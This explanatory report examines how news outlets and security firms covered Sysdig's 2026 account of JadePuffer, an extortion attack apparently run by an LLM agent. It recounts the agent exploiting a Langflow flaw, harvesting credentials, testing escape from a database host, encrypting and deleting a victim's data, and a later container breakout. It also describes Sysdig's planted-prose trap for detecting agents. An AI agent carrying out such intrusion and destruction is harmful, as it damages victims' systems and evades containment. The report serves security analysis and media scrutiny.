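# Press and security industry reaction to Sysdig's JadePuffer "agentic ransomware" report

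## What Sysdig reported

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig made public an extortion attack by an operator it named JadePuffer. Sysdig's researchers concluded that a program built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had carried out the technical steps of the attack, from the break-in to the ransom note. They called it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". News outlets, security firms and official bodies in several countries took up the claim in the following weeks. Almost all of what they wrote goes back to one report, *JADEPUFFER* (2026), by Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research.

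Ransomware is malicious software that makes a victim's data unusable, usually by encrypting it, so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Many criminal groups also copy the data first and threaten to publish it if the victim refuses to pay. These attacks have normally needed people who could break into a network, find passwords, move between machines and recognise the data worth holding to ransom.

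An LLM on its own only produces text, which can include working code. An LLM agent is a program that runs the model in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. An ordinary attack script follows steps its author fixed in advance and tends to fail when the target differs from what the author expected. An agent can read an error message and write new code in response.

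Sysdig sells runtime security software, which monitors cloud systems while they run and raises an alarm at suspicious behaviour. In March 2026 it launched a version for AI coding agents, according to TechIntelPro's *Sysdig launches runtime security for AI coding agents*. The JadePuffer report came from the company's Threat Research Team, which Sysdig says discovers the latest attacks and provides defences against them. Sysdig therefore has a commercial interest in such attacks, and Clark recommends runtime threat detection, among other measures.

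### The terms Sysdig introduced

Clark defines agentic ransomware as "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". The term describes how someone conducts an attack, which need not involve new malware. In this case, the agent encrypted the victim's records with a function built into the victim's database software.

Clark also uses the term "agentic threat actor" (ATA) for an operator who relies on an AI agent to carry out the attack instead of working the tools themselves. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026), published a month before the JadePuffer report, had already used the term in describing a different intrusion, where an LLM drove the attacker's operations in place of a human at a keyboard. Sysdig strategist Crystal Morin gave the fullest definition three weeks after the JadePuffer report, in *Four ways AI has fundamentally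 changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026). For her the defining feature is autonomy: the agent reads the output of each step, works out what to do next and continues without a person deciding at every turn. A human who prompts an LLM during an attack leaves gaps in the timeline while thinking, she writes, whereas an ATA "doesn't pause".

Other companies adopted the terms, sometimes defining them more loosely. Danielson (2026), writing for the security firm Huntress in *What Is an Agentic Threat Actor (ATA)?*, applied the term to adversaries who use AI agents for stages of an attack "with limited human involvement". The security company WatchGuard introduced "Agentic" as a new type of ransomware and ATA as a new type of attacker in the JadePuffer entry of its public ransomware catalogue (WatchGuard, *Ransomware*).

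Sysdig's report formally uses the name JadePuffer for the operator, but at one point Clark writes of JadePuffer's "system prompt", the standing instructions a developer gives to a model, as if the name referred to the model. The distinction matters because a person chose the victim and set up the servers, as Clark confirmed in an interview a few days after publication.

### From Langflow to the database server

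The attack involved two machines. The first was an internet-facing server running Langflow, open-source software for building AI applications. The second, which Clark calls the true objective, was a third party's production database server. Sysdig monitored the first machine and pieced together events on the second from payloads (pieces of attack code) and other traces captured on the first. Clark doesn't say who owned the Langflow server, but the report mentions a file saved "inside the jail" and text planted for the attacker to find, which suggest that Sysdig ran the server as a decoy.

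The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow that lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. A fix had existed for more than a year, according to Paganini's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an article on the news site Security Affairs, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025.

Once inside, the agent took stock of the machine and searched it for secrets. It looked for:

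- access keys for AI providers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek
- credentials for cloud services, with explicit coverage of the Chinese providers Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei alongside the large American ones
- cryptocurrency wallets and the phrases that unlock them
- database passwords and configuration files.

The agent also copied the contents of Langflow's database into local files, searched the files and deleted them. Then it scanned the internal network and tried default passwords on the services it found. The passwords worked on a MinIO file store, and the agent took files from it whose names suggested they contained credentials. To keep its access, it set up a scheduled task on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker's command-and-control server every 30 minutes. Attackers use such servers to communicate with compromised systems.

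The database server ran MySQL, a common database program, and Nacos, an Alibaba configuration service that holds the settings the parts of a large application need to find and work with one another. The agent connected to the database with root credentials, which give full control over it, and attacked Nacos by several routes at once. It tried a login bypass known since 2021 and tried to forge a login token with Nacos's default signing key, which has been public since 2020. The response indicated that this installation used a custom key, and the agent gave up on the forgery. In the conclusions, Clark lists an unchanged default key among the old weaknesses behind the attack, which is hard to reconcile with that response. The remaining route was to add a new administrator account directly to the database that Nacos relies on.

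This last step produced the figure that later coverage repeats most often. The new account did not work at first, and Clark gives the times at which the agent tried it, changed it and tried again:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | The agent adds the administrator account |
| 19:34:36 | A login with the new account fails |
| 19:34:48 | The agent tries the default Nacos login and also prepares a simpler password |
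| 19:35:07 | The agent deletes the faulty account and creates it again by a different method |
| 19:35:18 | The login succeeds |

Systems store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash. Clark explains that the first payload called a separate program to make the hash, and that if this program could not find the necessary software library, the database would have received a blank. The corrective payload, 15 lines long, loaded the library directly and checked that it was available before creating the account again. The widely quoted 31 seconds is the time between the failed login and the sending of this payload. The successful login came 11 seconds later, so the whole recovery took 42 seconds. Clark timed only this one correction, but ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team,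 presented the timing as a general rate at which the agent could adapt to errors.

The agent also spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database into the host machine. Clark reports no successful escape. The agent cleaned up after its tests, wrote a marker recording that it had finished, and began the extortion.

### Encryption, ransom note and deletion

The agent encrypted all 1,342 Nacos configuration records and deleted the original table together with its history. It left the ransom note in a new database table, with a Bitcoin address for payment and a Proton Mail address for contact. Two minutes later another payload inserted the note again, this time with the exact number of records.

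According to the note, the attacker had also encrypted customer data and personal information, but the payload Clark published encrypts only the Nacos records. The note also lists the cipher as AES-256, while MySQL uses AES-128, which has a shorter key, by default. Clark thinks the cipher discrepancy makes no practical difference.

The agent generated a random encryption key and printed it once in the program's output, but did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying the ransom.

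The agent then deleted rows, and later whole databases, leaving comments in the code about its choice of targets. In one comment, it introduced a list of "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI means return on investment) and wrote that the data was already backed up to another server. In another, it identified a database as the largest.

Clark counts more than 600 distinct payloads over the operation and describes the period only as "a compressed window". In August, on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark put the number at 600 to 800, and Morin estimated that the extortion phase, up to the destruction of the production database, lasted about 30 minutes.

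### Sysdig's evidence for an AI agent

Sysdig saw the code that arrived at the Langflow server and what came back, and inferred from these that an LLM was choosing the steps. It did not see the agent itself. Clark offers four lines of evidence, which the report calls independent.

Sysdig cites the comments in the code as one sign that an LLM wrote it. The payloads are full of plain-language comments explaining the reason for each step and how the targets rank. Clark argues that human attackers don't annotate short, disposable commands this way, while LLMs do so by default when they write code. Sysdig calls such code "self-narrating".

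Another is the speed and precision with which the agent corrected its errors. The main example is the administrator account, which the agent repaired in 31 seconds. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause, and write and send the correction. Clark also cites other corrections. When the MinIO file store returned its listing in a different format from the one requested, the next payload could read the new format. When MySQL blocked the deletion of a database because records elsewhere depended on it, the next payload turned off the dependency check, deleted the database and turned the check back on. Clark stresses that each correction fitted the particular fault, whereas a simple script would only have retried the same thing.

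The third line of evidence is the attacker's response to ordinary prose that Sysdig had planted on the target. The attacker took an action that, in Clark's judgement, made sense only if something had read and understood the text. The same behaviour recurred in sessions weeks apart. Clark discloses neither the text nor the action, but he later explained the method on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. The researchers hide the location of a resource inside encoded paragraphs, sometimes in a rare language, and watch whether the visitor goes there. Because the location appears only as part of the prose, a script that searches for patterns cannot extract it. Sysdig had used a similar trap in the case it published on 4 June. Clark says the researchers placed a marker in an error message, and the attacking agent sent a request to the address mentioned there.

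The last item is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It is the standard example of its format in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so it probably appears many times in LLM training data. The wallet is also live, with 737 confirmed transactions and about 46 bitcoin received. Its balance is zero because someone has moved every deposit on immediately. Clark gives two possible explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to an unconnected third party who collects stray payments. Or the operator may have supplied their own wallet, whose address happens to match the documentation example. Sysdig could not tell which, and the report labels the item an "unresolved payment-address question". Clark (2026) restated the case for autonomy in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July without using the address.

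### What the report leaves unknown

Clark does not name the victim, its country, its industry, or the model that drove the agent. The timestamps have hours and seconds but no date.

Sysdig also had no access to the agent's system prompt or configuration, so its researchers could not establish what the operator had asked for or how much of the ransom note came from the model. Sysdig found the contact address in no threat database, victim forum or abuse report, and the name of the table that held the note matched no earlier family of MySQL ransom attacks. Clark leaves open whether the model invented these details and the Bitcoin address, or whether they were the operator's real arrangements. By 21 July, Morin was describing the ransom demand as LLM-generated without that reservation.

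The report also gives the origin of the database server's root credentials as unknown. Sysdig did not see the agent collect them from the victim's systems. Clark later said that someone had obtained them in an earlier compromise and handed them to the operation, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*.

It is also uncertain whether the attacker kept a copy of the victim's data. The only sign of one is the agent's own comment about a backup, which Clark treats as an unverified assertion. The server's address appears nowhere else in the captured material. Clark was somewhat firmer in the follow-up report, writing that Sysdig had found no evidence of data theft in the first campaign. If there was no copy, the deleted databases were lost unless the victim had its own backups.

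### Sysdig's conclusions

Clark states that none of the individual techniques was new or sophisticated. The agent used published flaws and default passwords against neglected systems. Clark considers the attack notable because a model combined these steps into a complete extortion operation.

Clark concludes from this that an operator no longer needs deep expertise in any one stage of an attack. The "skill floor" for ransomware, the least expertise a person needs to run it, "has dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent". Clark adds that this cost could be close to zero if the operator uses what Sysdig calls LLMjacking, which means running AI models on stolen accounts so that someone else gets the bill. Morin cites estimates that LLMjacking could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Sysdig presents no evidence that JadePuffer's agent ran on a stolen account.

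Clark also expects more attacks of this kind, and expects them to target older unpatched flaws, since an agent can try a great many at almost no cost. According to the report, one advantage for defenders is that the agent comments on its own code, which gives them a written statement of the attacker's intentions to search for.

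## How news outlets in different countries worded the claim

Sysdig presented JadePuffer as "what we assess to be the first documented case of agentic ransomware". "We assess" makes the claim one company's judgement, and "documented" allows for earlier attacks that nobody noticed or described in public. News sites in Europe, the United States and Pakistan covered the story between 3 and 14 July 2026, and many dropped one or both of these qualifications.

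### Attribution in headlines and text

Several headlines qualified the claim with a reporting verb or quotation marks. In the British trade magazine Infosecurity, Muncaster (2026) used "claim" in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*. The Next Web used "say" in *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026), as did ITPro in the second half of the headline that begins *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. TechRadar put the claim in quotation marks in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*. The French site Developpez.com put them around only the word "première" ("first") in *Un agent IA mène la « première » attaque par ransomware*.

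Other headline writers used "uncover" or "identify", which imply that the attack really was the first of its kind, so they vouched for the claim while seeming only to report it. The News International, from Pakistan, ran *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), and the US site HotHardware ran *Researchers Uncover First Fully Agentic AI Ransomware Attack* (Velasco, 2026). Campus Technology, also from the US, ran *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack*.

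Some headlines don't mention researchers. Two German examples are The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* and it-daily's *AI Agent Executes First Fully Autonomous Ransomware Attack*. Paganini's headline on Security Affairs also leaves them out, as does that of The Next Web's follow-up, published three days after its first article, *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026).

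Most of these outlets restored the attribution in their opening lines. Paganini wrote of "what it assesses to be" the first such operation, and it-daily of "what they describe as" the first. Velasco hedged without attributing the judgement to anyone, writing "what looks to be the first instance". People who saw only the headline, in search results or a news feed, would have missed these qualifications.

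*Descubren el primer ataque de ransomware generado por completo por una IA* (Erard, 2026), on the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, states the claim as fact throughout. So does *JadePuffer è il primo ransomware controllato da agente AI*, from Italy's Punto Informatico. Both credit the security news site BleepingComputer. BleepingComputer's own summary, preserved in OffSeq's *JadePuffer ransomware used AI agent to automate entire attack*, attributes the claim to researchers and includes the words "what they believe", so both articles dropped a hedge that was in their source. Asokan (2026), in *Sysdig Uncovers First Known Agentic AI Run Ransomware Campaign*, opened an English article with the same unattributed claim, so translation doesn't fully explain the difference.

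The table compares thirteen articles. It shortens the longer headlines and gives the Spanish and Italian ones in translation.

| Date (July) | Outlet | Country | Headline | "First" attributed to Sysdig? | Human role mentioned? | Anyone outside Sysdig quoted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Next Web | International | Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack | Yes | No | No |
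| 3 | Security Affairs, Paganini | International | First End-to-End AI-Driven Ransomware Operation | In text only | No | No |
| 5 | The News International | Pakistan | Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack | In text only | No | No |
| 6 | Infosecurity Magazine, Muncaster | UK | Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware | Yes | No | Fenix24 |
| 6 | The Next Web | International | An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack | In text only | No | No |
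| 6 | Hipertextual, Erard | International (Spanish) | First ransomware attack generated entirely by an autonomous AI discovered | No | No | No |
| 6 | HotHardware, Velasco | US | Researchers Uncover First Fully Agentic AI Ransomware Attack | Hedged in text | No | No |
| 6 | Punto Informatico | Italy | JadePuffer is the first ransomware controlled by an AI agent | No | No | No |
| By 7 | ITPro | UK | Cyber experts say they've identified the first case of "agentic ransomware" | Yes | Yes | Salt Security, Exabeam |
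| 8 | TechRadar | UK | Experts warn of the "first documented case of agentic ransomware" | Yes | No | No |
| 14 | Campus Technology | US | Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack | In text only | Yes | No |
| Undated | The Decoder | Germany | JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation | In text only | No | Keeper Security, via Hackread |
| Undated | it-daily | Germany | AI Agent Executes First Fully Autonomous Ransomware Attack | In text only | No | No |

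Fewer articles kept the word "documented" than kept the attribution. Only five of the thirteen contain the phrase "first documented": those in TechRadar, ITPro, Campus Technology and it-daily, and Paganini's, where it appears in a quotation from Sysdig. In their own sentences, Paganini, The News International and The Next Web wrote that Sysdig "has documented" the first attack. This changes the claim, because the first documented attack could have had undocumented predecessors, while the first attack could have had none. Even Muncaster, who was careful about attribution, wrote "the world's first".

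### Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar

In Infosecurity, Muncaster uses the verb "claim" for Sysdig's findings four times, counting the headline. The article also links to an earlier Infosecurity story about the "First Reported AI-Powered Ransomware", which might have made readers wonder in what sense JadePuffer was a first.

The magazine is not consistently cautious. In the short description it supplies to search engines, it writes that researchers have "revealed" the first campaign of this kind, without presenting this as a claim. Muncaster also summarises Sysdig as concluding that an attacker can now carry out the stages of a ransomware attack "without any operator expertise". Sysdig's own phrase, which Paganini quotes, was "without the operator possessing deep expertise in any one step". That could describe an operator with a general grasp of servers and networks but no specialism, whereas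 Muncaster's wording includes a complete novice.

TechRadar used stronger wording in its 8 July article. The full headline includes the words "dangerous JADEPUFFER attack run entirely by an LLM", and the text opens with the question "Has ransomware become self-aware?", which it never returns to. Sysdig had argued that a model chose the attack's steps and corrected its own errors, neither of which requires awareness. TechRadar also said that JadePuffer's arrival "essentially means that anyone can create and operate" a ransomware operation.

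TechRadar also got several details wrong. It reports that "various acts of destruction" took place before the agent reached the Nacos and MySQL server, but Sysdig reports that the destruction happened on that server. TechRadar also says the agent created no key, but the agent generated one and failed to save it.

TechRadar attributes "first" as carefully as Infosecurity does, using quotation marks in the headline and "what they believe to be" in the opening paragraph. Only its summary points lapse, crediting Sysdig with the name JadePuffer but assuming that the attack was the first. TechRadar exaggerates mostly in unsourced sentences where the writer interprets the attack, so attribution alone is a poor measure of restraint.

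### What the outlets kept and what they dropped

All thirteen articles identify Langflow as the way in, though Velasco calls it "Longflow". All except TechRadar's include the 31-second correction. Ten explain that paying would not have recovered the data, and nine report 1,342 encrypted records. A writer can copy these concrete details without much technical knowledge.

Some coverage misstated what the 31-second figure measures. The 31 seconds ended when the agent sent the corrective code, before the login succeeded. Velasco says the whole episode took 31 seconds, including the creation of a working account. Punto Informatico says the agent gained access to the server in that time. Sysdig invited the misreading by summarizing the sequence as "from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds", a line ITPro quotes.

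Fewer outlets repeated Sysdig's statements of uncertainty. Only The Next Web's first article, Paganini and it-daily reported that the origin of the database server's root credentials was unknown. Campus Technology gave its own explanation, writing that the agent "used harvested credentials" to reach the database server. This makes the attack look more autonomous than the evidence supports, because it implies that the agent found its own way from the first machine to the second.

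Writers disagreed about whether data was stolen. Sysdig could not confirm the agent's comment that it had backed up the data, and The Next Web, Paganini and Muncaster reported that uncertainty. TechRadar and it-daily stated that the agent made no backup. Erard treated the theft as fact, writing that the ransomware encrypted "la información exfiltrada" (the exfiltrated information).

Some outlets also dropped Sysdig's uncertainty about the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. Paganini gives both of Sysdig's explanations, that the address was a memorised example or that it was the operator's own wallet. ITPro also leaves the matter open, saying the address could be a coincidence or a hallucination. The Decoder considers training data the likely source. The News International calls the address "clearly a delusion", and Erard writes that the wallet was an example and did not really work, although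 Sysdig had found it to be live.

One error came from Sysdig's report, which contradicts itself on whether the Nacos server still had its default signing key. Five of the thirteen articles repeat the claim that it did. The Next Web, for example, refers to "a default signing key that no one had ever changed", and it-daily says the forged token helped the agent gain higher privileges. Paganini reproduces both versions, the second in a quotation from Sysdig, without noting the conflict. The writers evidently relied on Sysdig's summary of events and did not check it against the details later in the report.

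Only The Decoder told readers that the victim, the police and other security firms had not confirmed the account. It was also the only outlet to mention that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. But its headline is one of the least hedged in the table.

### The missing operator

Eleven of the thirteen articles leave out the person behind the attack. The phrase "no human at the keyboard" is part of the reason. Sysdig begins its report by observing that ransomware had always had "a human at the keyboard", or at least one writing its script. The Next Web put "no human at the keyboard" in both of its headlines, and Paganini and The News International used close variants. Strictly, the phrase means only that no person typed the commands. It leaves open who chose the victim and paid for the servers, but a reader can easily take it to mean that nobody was involved.

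Some writers resolved the ambiguity incorrectly. Punto Informatico wrote "senza nessun intervento umano" (without any human intervention). The Decoder wrote that a person used to plan the attack and pick the targets, and that, according to Sysdig, an AI agent had "taken over that entire role". In the Italian magazine Digitalic, Marino's (2026) *JADEPUFFER: un'AI ha condotto da sola un intero attacco ransomware* similarly said that someone had always chosen the victim and that JadePuffer breaks that rule. Sysdig's evidence did not support this, and by the time Marino's article appeared on 11 July, Clark had said publicly that a person chose the victim.

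Outlets also used the name JadePuffer for different things. Sysdig gave it to the operator, but The Next Web applies it to the agent and Velasco to "malicious software". Muncaster uses it for the campaign, and later mentions "the JadePuffer attackers". Asokan's article uses it for a "threat group". Under Sysdig's definition, a sentence such as "JadePuffer selected a target" is about someone who uses an AI agent, but if JadePuffer is a program, the sentence doesn't mention a person.

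ITPro and Campus Technology did mention the human. ITPro put "a catch" in its headline and wrote beneath it that the attack "still needed a human in the loop". That expression usually describes a person who supervises a system while it works, but ITPro was describing a person who set up the infrastructure, chose the victim and found "the initial credentials to break in". The last detail is slightly inaccurate, since the Langflow flaw required no login and the credentials were for the database server. Campus Technology cited TechCrunch on the human's part in the setup. Its own description, that no human was "directing individual steps once the attack was underway", was the most exact in the table.

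Clark described the human's part in public on 6 July, so earlier articles could not have reported it. On 8 July, TechRadar still contrasted the LLM with "a remote operator" and did not mention the person who set up the attack. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, a 6 July post for the security firm Expel, cautioned that the attack was less automated than the headlines suggested because a human still directs the model. Scholes also wrote that the attacker gave no Bitcoin address, although the ransom note contained one.

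### Country, type of outlet and date

The sample is small and mostly in English, with no more than three articles from any one country. It can show which framings appeared and how writers changed Sysdig's wording, but not how common each framing was in a country's press. Measuring what readers believed would take a survey or an experiment.

Within those limits, nationality explains little of the difference in wording. Among the British outlets, Infosecurity attributed the claim most consistently of all the outlets, ITPro gave one of the two accounts of the human's role, and TechRadar raised the question about self-awareness. The Decoder and it-daily are both German, but only The Decoder mentioned the lack of confirmation. In Italy, Punto Informatico stated "first" as a fact throughout, while Marino attributed it to Sysdig in the text and also reported that the origin of the root credentials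 is unknown.

The type of outlet is somewhat more clearly related to whether it quoted anyone outside Sysdig. The three articles in the table that did so come from publications on security, business technology and AI. Information Security Buzz, another specialist site, quoted Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular, who contrasted the headline with the age of the techniques. The site also hedged with the word "apparent" when it wrote of "little apparent need for human intervention". The consumer technology sites TechRadar, HotHardware and Hipertextual quoted nobody outside Sysdig. The pattern is loose, though, because Security Affairs and it-daily, which write for professionals, didn't either.

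The outside sources quoted were executives and researchers at security companies. They mostly discussed what defenders should do if Sysdig was right, so quoting them did not always add scrutiny. ITPro credited one of them, Sally Vincent of Exabeam, with the view that ransomware no longer requires skills, but the words it quotes from Vincent are about the speed of attacks on unpatched systems.

An article's date made the most difference to whether it mentioned the human's role. None of the eight articles dated 3 to 6 July mentions it, while two of the three later ones do. Attribution did not improve over time. The Next Web was more cautious on 3 July, when it reported that the origin of the credentials was unknown and said Sysdig called the case "a warning sign, not a crisis". By 6 July it had left out both points, removed "Researchers say" from the headline and added the subheading "The barrier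 to entry just collapsed". It had more articles from other outlets to cite by then, but no new evidence.

### Repetition taken for confirmation

Several of these articles retell other outlets' reporting. Erard, Punto Informatico and The News International all credit BleepingComputer, as does ThaiCERT in its notice for organisations in Thailand. The Next Web's second article credits BleepingComputer for some details and Business Insider with reporting the story first, although The Next Web had published its own article on it three days earlier. The Decoder took its outside comment from the news site Hackread. A reader who saw four or five of these pieces could easily have counted them as separate sources.

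The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, wrote in its analysis of the attack that reports by BleepingComputer, Security Affairs, The Register and The Hacker News, together with an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, had "corroborated" Sysdig's disclosure. But in the Security Affairs article, Paganini worked from Sysdig's report, quoted it at length and added no evidence from the victim, from investigators or from another company's monitoring.

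## What Sysdig said afterwards

The person behind the attack was first mentioned publicly on 6 July, five days after the report, when Michael Clark told CyberScoop that "a human still set up and pointed the operation". Clark said that person had also provided the command-and-control server and a staging server for stolen data, and had chosen the victim. His remarks appear well down in the article, *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, although the line under the headline includes the caveat that the agent "didn't accomplish every step".

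The interview also changed the account of where the database server's root credentials came from, which Clark had called unknown on 1 July. CyberScoop wrote that they did not come from the victim's systems, "indicating a person gained access to the credential through a prior compromise". The sentence is CyberScoop's own and reads as a deduction. Silicon Canals, a technology news site that drew on TechCrunch's reporting, stated as fact that the credentials came from an earlier compromise and that someone handed them to the operation. Neither outlet identifies that compromise or explains how Sysdig learned of it.

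The deduction is plausible. If the Langflow server was Sysdig's decoy, it is unlikely to have held a working password for a stranger's database. But the agent could have stolen the password from another machine in an earlier session, in which case no human would have needed to find it. Sysdig later edited its 1 July report online to link to a sequel, but did not change Clark's sentence calling the origin unknown.

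CyberScoop added a date missing from the report, late June 2026, and a statement from Clark that Sysdig had not seen operations against other victims. It also reported evidence that the attacker had used several AI models, and mentioned the OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini keys that the agent had accessed. This looks like a misunderstanding, because according to Silicon Canals, Clark told TechCrunch that those keys were loot and did not show what powered the agent. Microsoft researcher Geoff McDonald guessed on LinkedIn that the agent ran on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, with its safety training removed. McDonald's reason was that the leading companies' safeguards had held up in his own tests, which is indirect evidence at best.

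### Which tasks fell to the human and which to the agent

The table divides the attack into tasks, based on the 1 July report and the interview. Entries that name the agent are accurate only if Sysdig was right to infer that an LLM chose the steps.

| Task | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the operation | Human | Clark's interview |
| Providing the command-and-control server | Human | Clark's interview |
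| Providing the staging server | Human, according to Clark | Clark's interview; in the captured payloads, the server's address appears only in a comment in the agent's code |
| Choosing the database server as the victim | Human, according to Clark | Clark's interview, with no evidence published |
| Choosing the Langflow server as the way in | Unknown | Clark addresses it in neither place |
| Obtaining the root credentials | Probably human | CyberScoop's deduction |
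| Breaking into the Langflow server | Probably the agent | Clark credits "JadePuffer" with the break-in and the LLM with what immediately followed |
| Searching for secrets and scanning the network | Agent | Captured payloads |
| Taking over Nacos and repairing the failed account | Agent | Captured payloads and their timing |
| Deciding that the attack should end in extortion | Unknown | Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions |
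| Encrypting records and deleting databases | Agent | Captured payloads |
| Composing the ransom note and its contact details | Unknown | The agent delivered the note, but the operator may have supplied some of the content |
| Answering the victim and collecting money | Unknown | No published evidence that either happened |

The tasks Clark attributed to the human all came before the agent's run. He did not describe anyone steering the attack while it was under way, though CyberScoop's summary that a person was "still heavily involved" could suggest that.

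There is also less evidence for what the human did than for what the agent did. Sysdig captured the payloads, but readers have only Clark's word for the human's part. Some of that part hardly needs proof, since somebody has to start an agent and arrange its servers. It is less certain how far the human chose the victim. An operator could have named one company, or could have given the agent a long list of exposed databases with stolen passwords and told it to pick, which would leave much more of the decision to the agent. Nothing Sysdig has published shows which of these happened.

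### Whether the interview contradicted the report

Clark evidently saw no contradiction. In the same interview, he again called the attack "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making", rather than by a person typing commands. His statements are consistent if "end-to-end" refers to execution, from the first look around the Langflow server to the ransom note. The 1 July report didn't mention who or what had picked the victim.

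The report's other phrase, "fully automated campaign", is harder to defend, because a campaign ordinarily includes deciding whom to attack and preparing the servers. Clark also used "target" in two senses. He called the database server the "intended target" without saying who intended it, but used "target prioritization" to mean the agent's ranking of things it found, such as databases to delete. A reader could easily take his concluding statement that an autonomous agent had "reasoned about its targets" to include the choice of victim.

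The credentials are a bigger problem for the original claim than the choice of victim, because obtaining a password is one of the technical steps of an attack. The agent found many secrets on the first machine, but by Clark's later account it used a password from outside to reach the second, which was the main target. So "end-to-end" isn't fully accurate even on the narrow reading.

Silicon Canals concluded that "the autonomy narrative unravels on closer inspection". That is too strong for the technical work, since the password was the only part that the interview no longer credited to the agent. The site made a better point about who gains from each version. Companies that sell defences against AI attacks benefit if buyers believe the attacker was fully autonomous. A less autonomous attacker suits the providers of open-weight models and the AI companies whose keys were among the stolen data.

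### An operator hidden behind a name

On the day of the interview, Aaron Walton, a threat intelligence specialist at the security firm Expel, complained in Scholes's post that other reports were applying JadePuffer, Sysdig's name for the operator, to "the agent and the actions of the LLM".

Walton worried this could lead people to blame AI for the attack instead of whoever used it, and to fear software that chooses its own victims. Walton said that, for now, "bad actors, who can be held accountable" still direct these attacks. Walton also thought this operator looked like an amateur.

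Walton aimed the criticism at "second hand reports", but Sysdig had helped to cause the confusion. Its report introduces JadePuffer as an operator and then describes almost entirely the behaviour of an LLM, because that was all its researchers could see. Nobody is likely to be held accountable soon, either. Sysdig told CyberScoop that JadePuffer's origins were unknown and that it did not overlap with any established criminal group or nation state. Nobody has publicly connected the name to a person. An investigator trying to find one would start with the servers, the mailbox and the stolen password, which accounts leave out when they treat JadePuffer as the name of a program.

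### How ITPro and UC Today took up the correction

ITPro began with Sysdig's claim of an operation "run entirely by a large language model" and reported Clark's clarification several paragraphs later. It then said that the LLM had managed "the rest of the attack", which is a fair summary but somewhat inconsistent with "entirely".

UC Today, a trade site about workplace communications, covered the human's role in more detail. In *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, McCann (2026) wrote on 7 July that a person had selected the victim, prepared the infrastructure and supplied credentials from an earlier compromise. McCann presented this as Sysdig's clarification of "early reports describing the operation as fully autonomous". That framing avoids blaming Sysdig, although its own report had said "fully automated".

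McCann also concluded that "fully autonomous ransomware remains out of reach for now". The interview doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that a person chose the victim in this case, but not whether an agent could have.

Like ITPro, McCann linked the stolen credentials to the initial break-in, which required none, and wrote that the AI did not "acquire its initial access". Silicon Canals also wrote that the credentials "got the agent through the door", but described the break-in correctly a paragraph later. The mistake attributes the break-in to the human, although Sysdig attributed it only to JadePuffer, and it hides the gap between the two machines.

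### ENCFORGE, the second attack

On 20 July, Sysdig reported a further intrusion. According to Clark, JadePuffer had returned to the same Langflow server, through the same flaw, after the 1 July report came out. This was probably on 3 July, though Clark's sentence is ambiguous. This time the attacker brought a finished ransomware program called ENCFORGE.

The intruder again searched for credentials and tested them on internal services. It then tried to download ENCFORGE but failed. Langflow was running in a container, which keeps a program separate from the rest of the machine. But the container had access to the controls of Docker, the software that manages containers, and that access is enough to take over the whole machine. The intruder wrote a series of scripts that used this access to get ENCFORGE out of the container and run it on the machine itself, first in a trial that only scanned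 the files and then with encryption switched on.

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including trained AI models, the datasets used to train them, and the indexes that AI applications use to search documents. Clark's best evidence that the AI files were a deliberate choice is the program's built-in help text, which uses two AI model formats as examples when explaining how to add more file types. The list itself is weaker evidence, because Clark names 22 AI and data formats and five used on Apple computers but doesn't say what most of the others are. The program also contains code to shut down Outlook, Word and OneNote on Windows, which suggests that its author had ordinary office computers in mind too.

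Clark put the cost of rebuilding a production model at $75,000 to $500,000, including computing time and engineers' work, but did not show the calculation.

In the first attack, in June, paying the ransom was useless because the agent had thrown away the only key. ENCFORGE encrypts the files with a new key on each run, then locks that key with a public key built into the program. Whoever holds the matching private key can decrypt the files, so a victim who paid could in principle get them back. Sysdig nevertheless titled its report "ransomware built to destroy AI models". Clark also wrote that an organisation "can't simply restore" a trained model, but he recommended keeping offline copies of models, from which an organisation could restore them.

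### The link to JadePuffer

Sysdig attributed the attack to the same operator mainly because ENCFORGE's ransom note contains the same Proton Mail address as the June note. Clark calls this the strongest link. But Sysdig had published it on 1 July, and Clark says the new attack came later, so an imitator could have copied the address.

Both reports also list the same internet address as the source of the attacks. That is harder for an imitator to copy, unless the address belongs to a proxy or rented server that several people use. The shared address and the return to the same Langflow server make a single operator the most likely explanation, but Clark's "This is the same operator" implies a certainty that the evidence doesn't support.

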